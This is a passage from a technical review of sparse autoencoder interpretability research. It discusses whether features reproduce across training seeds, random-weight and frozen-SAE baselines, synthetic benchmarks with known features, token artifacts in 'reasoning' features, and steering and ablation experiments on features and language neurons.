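For features that respond to spelling, the two measures may well agree. A feature for words beginning with "Tor" should usually stop firing when a paraphrase uses another word, and features of this kind are common among those that don't return after retraining. None of these studies measured both properties on the same features. Running a paraphrase test separately on the stable and unstable features of one SAE would be simple, and would show how often a feature passes one test and fails the other.

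### Making features more reproducible

One remedy is to penalize large weights during training. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, added the term

λ · ( ‖W_enc‖² + ‖W_dec‖² )

to the objective of TopK SAEs on Pythia-70M. W_enc and W_dec are the tables of encoder and decoder weights, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Because they fixed the length of every decoder vector at 1, the penalty affected only the encoder. Among live features, the share that three runs had in common rose from under 2% to about 35%, by the strict criterion that both encoder and decoder vectors match.

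However, most of the features died. In one SAE with k = 40, the number of live features fell from 16,384 to 1,699. If the reported percentages of shared features apply to that SAE, the number of shared features rose from at most about 330 to about 600, a much smaller gain than the percentages suggest. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that an ordinary SAE with about 1,500 features would learn much the same features, but they did not train one for comparison.

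Their SAEs were also unusually hard to reproduce without the penalty. Fewer than 10% of features had a decoder match, whereas Lim and colleagues found matches in both other runs for 64% of features at the same layer of the same model, though with half as many features and a somewhat different training recipe. The penalty might therefore help less when an SAE is already fairly reproducible.

A second remedy is to combine several runs. Gerasimov and colleagues collected the features of independently trained SAEs and dropped any feature with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to one already in the collection. They estimated how often each remaining feature returned, took the 16,384 most reproducible ones as a new dictionary and trained it briefly, on about 2 million tokens. The new SAE reconstructed the activations almost as well as an ordinary one, and its average automated interpretation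 score was slightly higher (0.850 against 0.818). But it did slightly worse on two tests of whether its features can isolate a concept in the model.

Selecting features by reproducibility requires training the autoencoder several times, though a modest number of runs is enough. It also favours common patterns over rare ones, so a rare but real feature could be missing from the new dictionary. Every selected feature had returned in at least about 30% of runs, but the brief training partly undid the selection, and some features drifted to lower probabilities. Training moved these features towards less reproducible directions because that improved the reconstruction, which is further evidence that such directions carry some real information about the activations.

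## Tests against random models and known answers

A test for meaningful features is useful only if meaningless features fail it. Suppose that half the features in a dictionary are meaningful and that 90% of those pass some test. If 85% of the meaningless features also pass, passing raises the probability that a feature is meaningful from 50% to only 51%. If just 10% pass, it raises the probability to 90%. We can't measure the pass rate of meaningless features in an ordinary language model, because nobody knows which of its features are meaningful.

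Some researchers replace the learned parameters of a language model or an SAE with random numbers and check how many features still pass the tests. Others generate artificial activations from features they have chosen and check how many of those features an SAE finds.

### Interpretation scores on untrained models

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained TopK SAEs on Pythia models of five sizes, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared each trained model with four altered versions:

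- a model with random weights throughout, drawn to match the mean and variance of each trained table of weights
- the same, except that the model keeps its trained embeddings, the lists of numbers that stand for tokens at its input and output
- the model's original starting weights, before any training
- the trained model with fresh random noise in place of each token's embedding, so that a word has a different embedding every time it occurs

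The last version is a noise control, because a description of the text should predict nothing about when its features fire.

For each SAE, the researchers sampled 100 features and had a Llama 3.1 model describe them. They then gave the same model passages with certain tokens marked, and it predicted from the description whether the feature had fired on those tokens. The score is the AUROC of these predictions, where 0.5 is chance.

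In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the results for the trained and random-weight versions overlapped, while the noise control stayed near chance. Sixteen example features from the trained model scored between 0.625 and 0.993, averaging 0.85. Four example features from the noise control, taken from layers 0 and 4, scored between 0.464 and 0.565.

The overlap was weaker in small models. Random models with 70 million parameters scored noticeably lower than larger random models. Bricken and colleagues had earlier found that interpretation scores separated a trained one-layer model from a random one. A control that works on a small model may therefore fail on a large one.

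Interpretation scores also depended little on the quality of the SAE. On the 1-billion-parameter model, Heap and colleagues trained a crude SAE with only twice as many features as activation dimensions and four active features per token. It reconstructed the activations much worse than the standard SAE, but its interpretation scores were similar.

### Why random models have interpretable features

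A feature from a random model can still track something real in the text. One feature from a model with random weights and embeddings fired on "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark". The model didn't need training to represent this token, because each token has its own embedding, even a random one.

Heap and colleagues show with a simplified model why such structure can survive random layers. Let z be a list of features of which only a few are active, and let the columns of D be their directions. If a random layer multiplies the activations by a table of weights W, then

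x = Dz becomes Wx = (WD)z

The directions change from D to WD, but the same few features are active, so an SAE can still look for them. Real layers are not purely linear, however. In tests on a small random network with a ReLU step, the outputs were easier to describe with few active features than the inputs were, even when the inputs were pure noise. Random layers may therefore add some of this sparse structure as well as preserve it. The researchers leave open which effect matters more in a full model.

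The comparison shows that a high interpretation score can come from the text and the architecture alone, so such a score isn't evidence that a feature reflects something the model learned. It doesn't show that nonsense also gets high scores, since the noise control scored near chance.

A second measurement, the entropy of each feature's activation across different tokens, did distinguish the trained model from the random ones. Entropy is near zero if a feature fires on a single token and higher if it fires on many. In the trained 6.9-billion-parameter model, two example features from layer 0 had entropies of 0.009 and 0.050, and two from layer 24 had 0.738 and 0.448. In random models, entropy stayed low in every layer, and the features with higher entropy tended to have poor interpretation scores. Only the trained model had features that fired on many different tokens and still matched their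 descriptions.

Requiring both properties would exclude most features of a random model. It would also exclude correct features for single words, so it works better for finding learned abstractions than for rejecting individual features as noise.

### Retraining an SAE on random GPT-2

Gerasimov and colleagues applied cross-seed stability to the same problem by training SAEs with different seeds on a GPT-2 model with random weights, using the same settings as for the trained model, and measuring how often each feature reappeared. They call this control a "dead-salmon" baseline, a name that recalls a brain-scanning demonstration in which standard statistics showed activity in a dead fish.

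In the trained model, a large share of features was stable over a wide range of thresholds for counting two features as a match. In the random model, the stable share fell sharply, leaving most features unstable. Features from the random model could still get high interpretation scores, so cross-seed stability showed a difference between the models that those scores would not have shown. For this model and SAE design, few features from the random model pass the stability test, as a useful test requires.

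However, this result is about whole dictionaries, while filtering features by stability requires a conclusion about individual features. The result doesn't imply that the unstable features of trained GPT-2 resemble those of random GPT-2, or that every stable feature of trained GPT-2 is meaningful.

The random model's features may be meaningful even though they are unstable. If they resemble the ones Heap and colleagues found, many correctly track single tokens. GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens and these SAEs had 16,384 features, so different runs may have picked different tokens or combined them differently. Repeating the control with a much wider dictionary would test this. If a larger share of features were then stable, the collapse in stability would be partly due to a shortage of features.

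The control also covers only TopK SAEs. ReLU SAEs had far fewer unstable features on trained GPT-2, but it is unknown whether they would also have fewer on random GPT-2. If they did, stability would be a weaker filter for ReLU SAEs.

### SAEs with random parts

Researchers can also leave the language model intact and randomize part of the SAE. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) compares fully trained SAEs with three restricted kinds. A frozen decoder keeps its random feature directions throughout training, so only the encoder learns. In a soft-frozen decoder, each direction can change but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random start. A frozen encoder keeps its random weights, so training can change only the firing thresholds and the decoder.

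The main tests used layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and dictionaries of 73,728 features. The table gives averages over three seeds for Batch TopK SAEs with 160 active features per token. "One feature" and "five features" give the accuracy of a classifier that detects a concept, such as a person's profession, from the one or five most relevant features. Causal editing tests whether swapping feature values can change one fact about a subject without changing others. For example, the edited model should place Paris in Japan but still give French as its language.

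| SAE | Variance explained | One feature | Five features | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

The average interpretation score was 0.90 for the fully trained SAE and 0.88 for the soft-frozen one. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that random baselines match trained SAEs, and that the usual metrics aren't enough to confirm that an SAE has learned meaningful features.

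Saying that the baselines match the trained SAE is too strong. The paper's headline comparison uses the best baseline for each task, and no single baseline does well on all of them. The frozen decoder comes closest on classification but is far behind on editing, while the soft-frozen decoder does the reverse. Across models and layers, the trained SAE was significantly better in all 30 comparisons for reconstruction, 21 of 30 for one-feature classification and 20 of 30 for editing. Three seeds per SAE are too few to establish that the trained SAE and the baseline are equal in the remaining comparisons.

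The interpretation score is based on descriptions of when a feature fires. The encoder determines this, and the soft-frozen SAE has a fully trained encoder, so that SAE's high score is unsurprising. The frozen encoder is the relevant baseline. Only about 30% of its features scored above 0.7 (guessing would score 0.5), while the trained SAE averaged 0.90. Still, 30% is a large share to have plausible descriptions when the encoder weights are random.

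The soft-frozen directions are also less random than they seem. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of a given concept's direction lying within the permitted distance of any starting direction is below 10⁻³¹⁵. This rules out close alignment, but a direction that satisfies the constraint can be

d = 0.8 s + 0.6 u

where s is the random start and u is any direction at right angles to it. If u is the direction of a real concept, the feature has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with that concept, whereas the best of 73,728 random directions would reach only about 0.09. When the researchers tightened the limit from 0.8 to 0.95, which reduces the possible similarity to about 0.31, the editing score fell only from 0.728 to 0.681. That result is better evidence for their argument than the main comparison.

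### What the scores can resolve

Small differences between trained and restricted SAEs may also reflect weak metrics. On layer 16 of Llama 3 8B, one frozen JumpReLU SAE explained none of the variance and classified concepts at chance (0.500), yet its editing score was 0.485, compared with 0.527 for the fully trained SAE. The editing score averages success at changing the intended fact and success at preserving the others, so an edit that does nothing should get about 0.5. The useful range in that layer was therefore only about 0.04, and a baseline 0.02 below the trained SAE has lost about half of it. At the Gemma layer in the table, the worst frozen SAEs scored between 0.40 and 0.43, so the range is wider and the strong result for the soft-frozen decoder is harder to attribute to a weak metric.

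Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, measured the noise in these metrics by running each evaluation five times on one Gemma Scope SAE from the same layer of Gemma 2 2B. For one-feature classification, a difference between two single evaluations is reliable only if it is at least 0.035. The trained SAE and the frozen decoder differ by 0.029, which is below that threshold. For the automated interpretation score, the threshold was 0.016, so a difference of 0.02 is barely detectable.

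The audit also found that scores on two other metrics, which test whether removing selected features affects one concept and spares others, can get worse as an SAE trains. One of them correlated negatively with true quality on synthetic data at some settings. These are the two metrics on which the pooled SAE that Gerasimov and colleagues built from reproducible features did slightly worse than an ordinary one, by 0.011 and 0.017. Both differences are within the noise Chanin measured at similar settings, so they are weak evidence against pooling.

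Cross-seed stability should easily separate a trained SAE from one with a frozen random decoder. Two frozen decoders with different seeds contain unrelated random directions, so almost none of their features can match at a cosine similarity of 0.7. Gerasimov and colleagues found that 56.3% of features were stable and 1.3% unstable in TopK SAEs with 16,384 features on this layer of Gemma 2 2B.

Those figures also bear on a suggestion by Korznikov and colleagues that ordinary SAEs learn "lazily", by making small adjustments to random directions. After 10% of training, many decoder directions in one JumpReLU SAE still had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 with their starts. Suppose two runs learned the same concept t from unrelated starts s₁ and s₂ and stopped at that distance. Their features would have a cosine similarity of

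(0.8 s₁ + 0.6 t) · (0.8 s₂ + 0.6 t) = 0.36

which is too low for a match. If more than half of the features return in nearly every run, their directions must eventually move much further from where they started. This holds for the smaller TopK dictionaries at least, and may not hold for one with 73,728 features.

### Recovering known features

Random controls measure how often meaningless features pass, but researchers need data with known features to measure how often an SAE misses real ones. Korznikov and colleagues generated activations in 100 dimensions from 3,200 random feature directions, with about 20 active at a time. They trained SAEs with the correct number of total and active features, and counted a true feature as recovered if its cosine similarity with any SAE feature was above 0.8.

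When all true features were equally common, a TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them. Batch TopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the true features; Batch TopK found three of the 3,200. With a more realistic mixture of common and rare features, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the true features and the others 7–9%, almost all of them among the most common. An SAE can therefore reconstruct activations fairly well from the wrong features.

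The low recovery rates are specific to a hard problem, in which the number of active features is a fifth of the number of dimensions. With that many active at once, the features are hard to tell apart. TopK's advantage also didn't carry over to real activations, where the gap between restricted and fully trained SAEs was about the same for TopK as for the other designs.

*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) is a larger and less crowded test, with 16,384 true features in 768 dimensions and about 34 active at a time. Individual features fire on anywhere from 0.05% to 40% of samples. Two thirds of them belong to hierarchies in which a specific feature can fire only if the more general one does, the condition that produces absorption. The SAEs have 4,096 features, so they can't represent every feature in the data, which is probably also true of SAEs for language models.

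Because the true firings are known, the researchers can match each SAE feature to its closest true feature and calculate its precision and recall. Recall here is the share of the true feature's firings that the SAE feature catches. A sensitivity test tries to estimate recall from paraphrases, but here nobody has to judge whether a text has the right meaning. No SAE design scored perfectly on both measures. Changing the number of active features raised one and lowered the other, as it did for first-letter features in language models.

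The benchmark doesn't yet give a settled ranking of designs. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that Matryoshka SAEs learned the best features despite poor reconstruction. Korznikov and colleagues ran the same benchmark with their own training settings and found Matryoshka SAEs the worst of four designs. The two groups scored recovery differently, and the first group's comparison didn't include ordinary TopK. All four designs in the second group's test recovered features better with k = 100 than with k = 20, even though the true number of active features was 34. Setting k too low did more harm than setting it too high, at least for finding the right directions.

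### Real features that don't return

The feature directions in SynthSAEBench are almost at right angles to one another, so it can't be used to test what happens when many real features share a small subspace, which Gerasimov and colleagues suspect is the source of much instability in language models. For this case, they built a synthetic model with 100 features in 32 dimensions, of which 80 point in unrestricted directions and 20 lie in a single plane. Each artificial activation is the sum of eight features, all at strength 1.

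On average, 1.6 of the eight come from the plane. If the eight are drawn at random without repeats, about half of all samples contain two or more plane features, and the SAE receives only their sum. For example, two features at 0 and 60 degrees add up to a point at 30 degrees, 1.73 from the centre. A single SAE feature at 30 degrees with an activation of 1.73 reproduces that point exactly, with one active feature instead of two. Training a TopK SAE therefore does little to favour the original 20 directions.

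The researchers trained TopK SAEs on this data with several seeds. The 80 ordinary features reappeared in nearly every run and closely matched the true directions. The 20 plane features reappeared with a probability of about 0.25 and matched the true directions poorly. The researchers built all 100 features into the data, so all are equally real. A filter that keeps features with a reappearance probability of at least 0.95 would keep the 80 and discard the 20.

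A random choice of directions within the plane doesn't fully explain a probability as low as 0.25, because four evenly spaced features would match every direction in the plane at a matching threshold of 0.7. Many of the SAE's features for this group probably point partly out of the plane and mix it with other features. The subspace they cover is still more similar between runs than expected by chance.

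The original directions can be partly recovered from what the SAE gets wrong. Take a sample with seven ordinary features and one plane feature g, and suppose the SAE reconstructs the seven correctly but uses its own feature ĝ in place of g. Then

x − x̂ + ĝ ≈ g

because the seven correct features cancel. Gerasimov and colleagues collected such corrected vectors from many samples, sorted them into clusters and used the cluster centres as new directions, which matched the true ones much better. The information was therefore present in the activations, and the SAE had failed to separate it. The method relies on knowing how many features share the plane, so it isn't yet a remedy for language models.

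In the random GPT-2 control, features of the untrained model rarely pass the cross-seed stability test, so passing is some evidence that a feature reflects learned structure. Failing is much weaker evidence against a feature, because real features fail whenever the SAE can divide their subspace in several equally good ways. A stable feature can also be mislabeled, since absorption could lead independent runs to learn an "S" feature with similar gaps.

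### The missing control for sensitivity

None of these studies of random models and restricted SAEs reports a paraphrase test or an activation probability for a given language or topic. The sensitivity studies by Tian and colleagues and by Huang and colleagues report no random control. It is therefore unknown how sensitive an untrained model's features would appear.

Features of a random model that respond to a single word might do well on the test that Tian and colleagues designed. If every example for a feature contains "Stark", a language model that writes similar texts will probably use "Stark" again, and the feature will fire. Such a feature is less likely to fire on full paraphrases, which replace many of the words, although they tend to keep names. Suppose, as an invented example, that features of a trained model stay active on 70% of paraphrases and those of a random model on 60%.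 Learning would then not be needed to explain most of the 70%. If the random model scored 20%, sensitivity would be much better evidence of learning.

A random encoder on a trained model would test whether the SAE's choice of features contributes to stability. A trained model may already have similar activations for a text and its paraphrase, in which case even randomly chosen directions would often fire on both. If they did so as often as trained features with the same activation frequency, the stability would come from the language model rather than the SAE.

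Activation probabilities by language also need to be compared with those from a random model. Tokens in the Devanagari script occur in Hindi but not in French, so even a random model could have features that fire for only one of these languages. Few single tokens make up more than 10% of a language's text, so the thresholds in SAE-LAPE might exclude most of these features. Running the method on a random model would show how many of its 540 language-specific features depend on training.

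With synthetic data, researchers could run a stricter check by keeping one true feature active, redrawing all the others and counting how often the matching SAE feature fires. Chanin has already built test cases for this on SynthSAEBench, including SAEs with random weights, an ideal SAE that uses the true directions, and a trained SAE with its decoder directions shuffled. A sound sensitivity measure should rank the ideal SAE far above the random ones. It would not detect that the shuffled decoder adds the wrong directions to the reconstruction, because the encoder alone determines when a feature fires.

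## Whether reliable firing means the model uses the feature

A feature that fires on every paraphrase and appears in every training run can still mislead the people who rely on it. Its label may be wrong. For example, a feature labelled "reasoning" might respond to the word "wait", which models often write when they reason. Or the label may be accurate, but the model would give the same output without the feature. Either problem can occur without the other, so a mislabelled feature can still affect the output. Amplifying the "wait" feature might make a model write the word more often, and so change how it reasons, even though the feature doesn't represent reasoning.

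### Features that respond to a few words

Researchers often look for reasoning features by comparing written reasoning with ordinary text and picking the features whose activations differ most. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, tested whether such features respond to reasoning or only to the vocabulary that comes with it. They sampled 1,000 texts from each of two reasoning datasets and 1,000 from a general web collection, and cut them into pieces of 64 tokens. They recorded each feature's highest activation in each piece and compared the two kinds of text with Cohen's d:

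d = (mean on reasoning text − mean on ordinary text) / pooled standard deviation

For each combination of model, layer and reasoning dataset, they kept the 100 features with the highest d. They found the tokens on which each feature fired most strongly and inserted three of them into ordinary text, at the start, at scattered positions or in place of random words. In other versions, they inserted short phrases, or tokens together with the words that usually precede them. They then recalculated d between ordinary text with and without the insertions, and classified each feature by its largest response to any version. The table pools the 14 combinations in their main results.

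| Response to inserted tokens | Features | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Large (d of at least 0.8) | 614 | 44% |
| Medium (0.5 to 0.8) | 167 | 12% |
| Small (0.2 to 0.5) | 255 | 18% |
| Negligible | 364 | 26% |

Ma and colleagues report that between 45% and 90% of the features responded, depending on the combination. The range drops to between 23% and 66% when only large responses are counted.

Even a large d doesn't show that the tokens explain everything the feature does, because d compares the change with the spread of activations in these texts, not with the feature's usual strength on reasoning. Suppose a feature usually reaches 10 on reasoning and is always zero on ordinary text. If the insertions raise it to 0.2 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.1, d is about 2.8, although the feature has reached only 2% of its usual strength.

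For features with a negligible response, Ma and colleagues had another model, Gemini 3 Pro, search for counterexamples. It proposed what the feature might be detecting, wrote text that fitted the proposal but contained no reasoning, and paraphrased the reasoning that had activated the feature most. Text without reasoning counted against the feature if it produced more than half of the feature's highest activation on the original samples. A paraphrase counted against it if the feature stayed below 5% of that activation. The search ran for up to ten rounds and stopped once it found three counterexamples of each kind. None of the 248 features tested qualified as a genuine reasoning feature. Many responded to openings such as "Let's break down" or to the formal phrasing of textbook problems.

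In Huang and colleagues' data, the strongest activations nearly always survived rewording. In this search they did not, because Gemini reworded the text to suppress them. The search shows that counterexamples exist but not how common they are, so a feature that fires on 95% of reasoning could still fail the search. The result would also be more informative if a feature with a well-established meaning, such as one for Arabic script, had passed the same search.

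### Why paraphrases can miss the trigger word

An ordinary paraphrase test would not have revealed the problem, as two hypothetical features illustrate. One fires whenever a text contains "wait", and the other fires whenever a text contains reasoning.

| Text | Feature for "wait" | Feature for reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning that contains "wait" | fires | fires |
| Reasoning without "wait" | does not fire | fires |
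| "Wait for the next bus" | fires | does not fire |
| Other ordinary text | does not fire | does not fire |

A paraphrase test of the "wait" feature starts with texts that activate it. If those texts are reasoning and 90% of the paraphrases keep "wait", the feature's sensitivity is 0.90, but this score reflects the paraphraser's choice of words. Correcting for chance doesn't help, because few unrelated passages contain "wait". If 1% of them do, the corrected score is still 0.90. Tian and colleagues' test is even less likely to expose the trigger, because its instructions tell the writing model to keep whatever all the examples share.

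To tell the two features apart, a researcher needs some texts that contain reasoning but not the word, and others that contain the word but no reasoning. Token insertion produces the second kind, and the search for counterexamples finds both.

Ma and colleagues also give a theoretical reason why an SAE might favour such words. Suppose that the activations during reasoning are

h = a·v + b·g

where v is a fixed direction for a word such as "wait", and g is a part that varies with the content of the reasoning and spreads over many other directions. A penalty on total activation reduces every feature by a fixed amount and sets the smallest to zero. Let a and b both be 1, let g spread over 100 directions, and let the reduction be 0.3. The feature for the word keeps an activation of 0.7. The other features have a typical size of only 0.1 before the reduction, so nearly all of them go to zero.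 By the study's formula, the SAE retains at most 0.3% of the squared length of g, even though g is on average as large as the part for the word. This calculation takes the feature directions as given, whereas a real SAE learns its own, so it shows how the bias could arise but not that it does.

The study's small steering experiment is hard to interpret. Ma and colleagues amplified three features in Gemma 3 12B, one at a time. The model's score on GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, fell from 37.9% to 13.6%, 20.2% and 33.3%. They call the benchmark changes minimal in their abstract, but the first two drops are large. Guessing among four options would score about 25%, well above 13.6%, so the intervention probably damaged the model's ability to answer at all.

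### Removing stable and unstable features

A correct label doesn't show that the model's output depends on the feature. Gerasimov and colleagues tested this for stable features, which return in at least 95% of retrained SAEs, and unstable ones, which return in at most 5%. They set randomly chosen features to zero in the SAE's reconstruction and measured how much variance it still explained. They then replaced GPT-2's own activations with the reduced reconstruction and measured how well the model predicted the next token. They removed four unstable features for every stable one because unstable features fire less often. They repeated each random draw ten times.

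Removing 4N unstable features reduced explained variance only slightly and made next-token prediction only modestly worse. Removing N stable features harmed both far more. The study plots these effects as curves without giving numbers. This SAE has about 1,600 unstable features and 8,550 stable ones, so N can't exceed about 400. At that limit, the test would compare removing every unstable feature with removing fewer than 5% of the stable ones.

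Unstable features fire on 0.18% of tokens on average and stable ones on 0.44%, so 4N unstable features fire about 1.6 times as often in total as N stable ones (4 × 0.18 = 0.72, against 0.44). The smaller effect of the unstable features therefore isn't due to rarity.

The difference between stable and unstable features may be partly due to how strongly they fire. Gerasimov and colleagues chose the ratio to roughly equalize total activation, which it would do if unstable features fired about 61% as strongly as stable ones. But the error from removing a feature grows with the square of its activation, so the unstable features would still add only about 61% as much squared error, ignoring overlaps between features. The researchers ran a version that restores the reduced reconstruction to its original length, but this doesn't undo the larger change in direction from removing a stronger feature.

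Adjusting for the size of an intervention can even reverse a comparison between features. *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure* (2026) compared the rarest tenth of a trained dictionary's features with features of matching frequency in an untrained one. The trained dictionary's features changed the model's predictions 0.68 times as much as the untrained dictionary's, but 1.69 times as much per unit of change to the activations. Both differences were statistically significant. Once the study accounted for the size of the intervention, frequency no longer predicted a feature's effect in either dictionary.

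Matching average frequency also does not ensure that the two groups fire on similar tokens. Many unstable features fire on punctuation and word fragments, where the next token may be easier or harder to predict than elsewhere. The averages can hide exceptions. Delisle and Tan found that most of the 50 most important features in their GPT-2 dictionary did not return in another run, because they were pieces of one dominant direction. That is hard to reconcile with the weak effect of unstable features here. The two studies trained different dictionaries and may have treated extreme activations differently, but neither experiment resolves the disagreement.

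### When another feature can do the same work

Removing a feature may have little effect even if the model uses it, because other features may carry the same information. *Many Are My Names* (2026) gives this as a reason to steer with features instead of removing them. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) gives an example from GPT-2, using sentences where the right answer is the name of the person who received something. Ten features each fired selectively when a particular name was the right answer. Removing one reduced the model's preference for that name by 0.67 logits on average, which roughly halves the odds in its favour, and had essentially no effect on other prompts. Yet the model didn't need even the ten features together, because it had other ways to reach the answer.

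Their firing pattern correctly indicated which prompts each feature would affect, but it could not have indicated how much the model relied on it.

### Interventions on language neurons

Language-specific neurons are a good test of whether activation probability identifies useful places to intervene, because researchers select them by how often they fire in each language. Tang and colleagues showed that switching off neurons selected by LAPE mainly harms performance in the intended language. Mondal and colleagues then asked whether adjusting such neurons could improve a model's performance in that language.

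They trained Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral Nemo on tasks in English and tested them in other languages. During testing, they replaced the activations of the target language's neurons with a fixed value, such as the neurons' average on Wikipedia text in that language. In XNLI, the model judges whether one sentence follows from another, and in XQuAD, it answers a question about a passage. The table shows Llama 3.1's accuracy with neurons selected by LAPE.

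| Task and language | No intervention | Neurons at their average | Neurons at zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| XNLI, Vietnamese | 80.5 | 79.5 | 79.8 |
| XNLI, Hindi | 75.0 | 75.2 | 74.4 |
| XNLI, Urdu | 70.0 | 70.4 | 68.5 |
| XQuAD, Vietnamese | 41 | 40 | 32 |
| XQuAD, Hindi | 38 | 40 | 23 |
| XQuAD, Chinese | 56 | 10 | 33 |

No intervention helped consistently. Fine-tuning only the language-specific neurons didn't help either, and gave much the same results as fine-tuning random ones. Mondal and colleagues suggest that the neurons are also involved in solving the task, so that overwriting them destroys information the model needs.

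They also conclude that setting the neurons to zero does little harm to task performance, even though it makes the model worse at predicting text in that language. This holds for XNLI, where accuracy fell by at most 1.6 points in either model. On XQuAD, however, zeroing the LAPE neurons lowered scores by between 9 and 33 points in all six combinations of model and language, while zeroing neurons selected by the 90th-percentile rule lowered them by at most 5. The results may differ because XNLI requires only a choice among fixed labels, while XQuAD requires an answer in the language itself. Whether the model "uses" these neurons therefore depends on which output one measures.

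Rahmanisa, Andrylie and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Influence of Amplifying Language-Specific Neurons*, had more success in changing the language of a model's answers. They took factual sentences in one language, such as Indonesian, amplified another language's neurons, and compared the probabilities of the same answer in the two languages:

δ = log p(answer in the target language) − log p(answer in the original language)

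Their score is the share of sentences for which the intervention raises δ. It averaged over 90% with the best settings, and often reached 100%. But any increase counts, however small, so a score of 100% doesn't mean that the model switched languages every time. The score was close to 50% in most of the models for Indonesian to Malay, two very similar languages.

Better control over language did not generally improve answers. In six models, amplifying a language's own neurons changed average accuracy on XWinograd, a test of commonsense reasoning, by −0.8 to +1.3 points. Amplifying another language's neurons lowered it by 3.4 to 7.2 points.

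Rahmanisa and colleagues also tested neurons that were active in every sentence of a language, whether or not they were active in other languages. Amplifying these neurons generally lowered task performance, and they were worse than LAPE neurons at shifting the language, so selectivity was more useful here than reliable firing alone.

### Choosing features by input or by output

The effect of removing a feature depends on its activation and on how strongly the output responds to it at that moment. For a small change, the average effect is roughly

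E[f·g] = E[f]·E[g] + Cov(f, g)

where f is the feature's activation and g is the slope of the output along the feature's direction. Ranking features by mean activation uses only E[f]. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) shows that the covariance can have either sign and can exceed the other term, especially for features that fire rarely.

For example, suppose a feature fires at 10 on 1% of tokens, so its mean activation is 0.1, and the average slope is also 0.1. Multiplying the averages gives 0.01. If the slope is 2 on the tokens where the feature fires, the true average effect is 0.2, twenty times as large. If the slope is zero on those tokens, removing the feature does nothing.

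Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, measured the difference between detecting a word and producing it. They used the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step directly to a feature's direction and lists the tokens the feature should promote. They kept the top 20. A feature's input score is the share of its most strongly activating tokens that appear on this list. For the output score, they amplified the feature while the model read "In my experience," and measured the rise in

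(1 − r/V) · p

where p is the probability of the list's best-ranked token, r is that token's rank and V is the size of the vocabulary.

Among 100 features from each layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, high input scores were common in early layers and high output scores in late ones, and few features scored high on both. A layer-8 feature that fired on "primary" had an input score of 0.82 and an output score near zero. Amplifying it strongly made the model repeat "school", as if continuing from the word "primary". A layer-22 feature for "hair" had an input score of zero and an output score of 0.81, and amplifying it moderately made the model write fluent sentences about hair.

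Keeping only features with output scores above 0.9 roughly doubled the number of promoted tokens in the generated text, while discarding features at random had no clear benefit. Some of this gain is expected, because the output score and the measure of success both count tokens from the same list. AxBench, a benchmark in which a language model rates the steered text, is a more independent test. The abstract reports a two- to threefold improvement on AxBench, but relative to scores from an earlier study. In the paper's own runs, selecting by output score raised the average from 0.293 to 0.546 at one layer and from 0.387 to 0.470 at another. The selected features also cover fewer concepts, presumably the easier ones to steer.

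Arad and colleagues conclude that the inputs on which a feature fires are of little use in predicting how well it will steer, but their input score doesn't measure reliable firing. A feature that always fired on the word just before "hair" would have an input score of zero. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) provides other evidence for the conclusion. It found across several tasks that the features with the strongest statistical link to a behaviour were not the best set for steering it.

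### Reliable firing with changing effects

Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) test reliable firing most directly, in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*. They gave Gemma 2 2B four kinds of task in which the prompt sets the rules, such as copying the word that followed an earlier sequence, or translating a word after seeing some examples. Using 50,000 correctly answered prompts for each task, they selected SAE features active at the last token in at least 90% of cases and across at least 90% of prompt families. Only 4 to 78 features qualified for each combination of task and SAE design.

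They then removed all the features in each selected set at once. For comparison, they removed equally large sets of other features with similar frequency and strength, 20 times per task. The table gives the range of accuracy across the four tasks. Accuracy before removal was 100% because they used only prompts the model had answered correctly.

| SAE design | After removing the selected features | After removing matched features |
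|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 71.3–95.7% | 93.4–98.7% |
| TopK | 18.4–72.9% | 93.6–98.2% |
| Matryoshka Batch TopK | 17.9–66.0% | 92.1–97.5% |

In this case, reliable firing identified features that mattered. If the matched features were chosen using the same prompts, they must have fired less reliably than the selected ones, because every feature that met the 90% standard was already in the selected set. Still, they fired nearly as often and as strongly, and they were much less important. The experiment doesn't show that each selected feature was necessary, since the researchers removed them together.

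Hoang and colleagues next asked whether removing a single feature has the same effect every time. They call their method Feature-Effect Geometry Analysis. For each prompt on which a feature is active, they run the model on the SAE's reconstruction with and without the feature and record the change in the score of every possible next token. They keep up to 64 prompts per feature, scale each list of changes to length 1 and compare the lists:

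C = average cosine similarity between the effects on two different prompts

If removing the feature always shifts the scores in the same direction, C is 1. But removing a copying feature might lower only the score for "apple" on one prompt and only the score for "car" on another. These effects are at right angles, so C is 0 even though the model uses the feature on both prompts. A low C can have several causes, so the method then tests whether the effects lie along one line in opposite directions, form a few clusters, or stay within a small number of dimensions.

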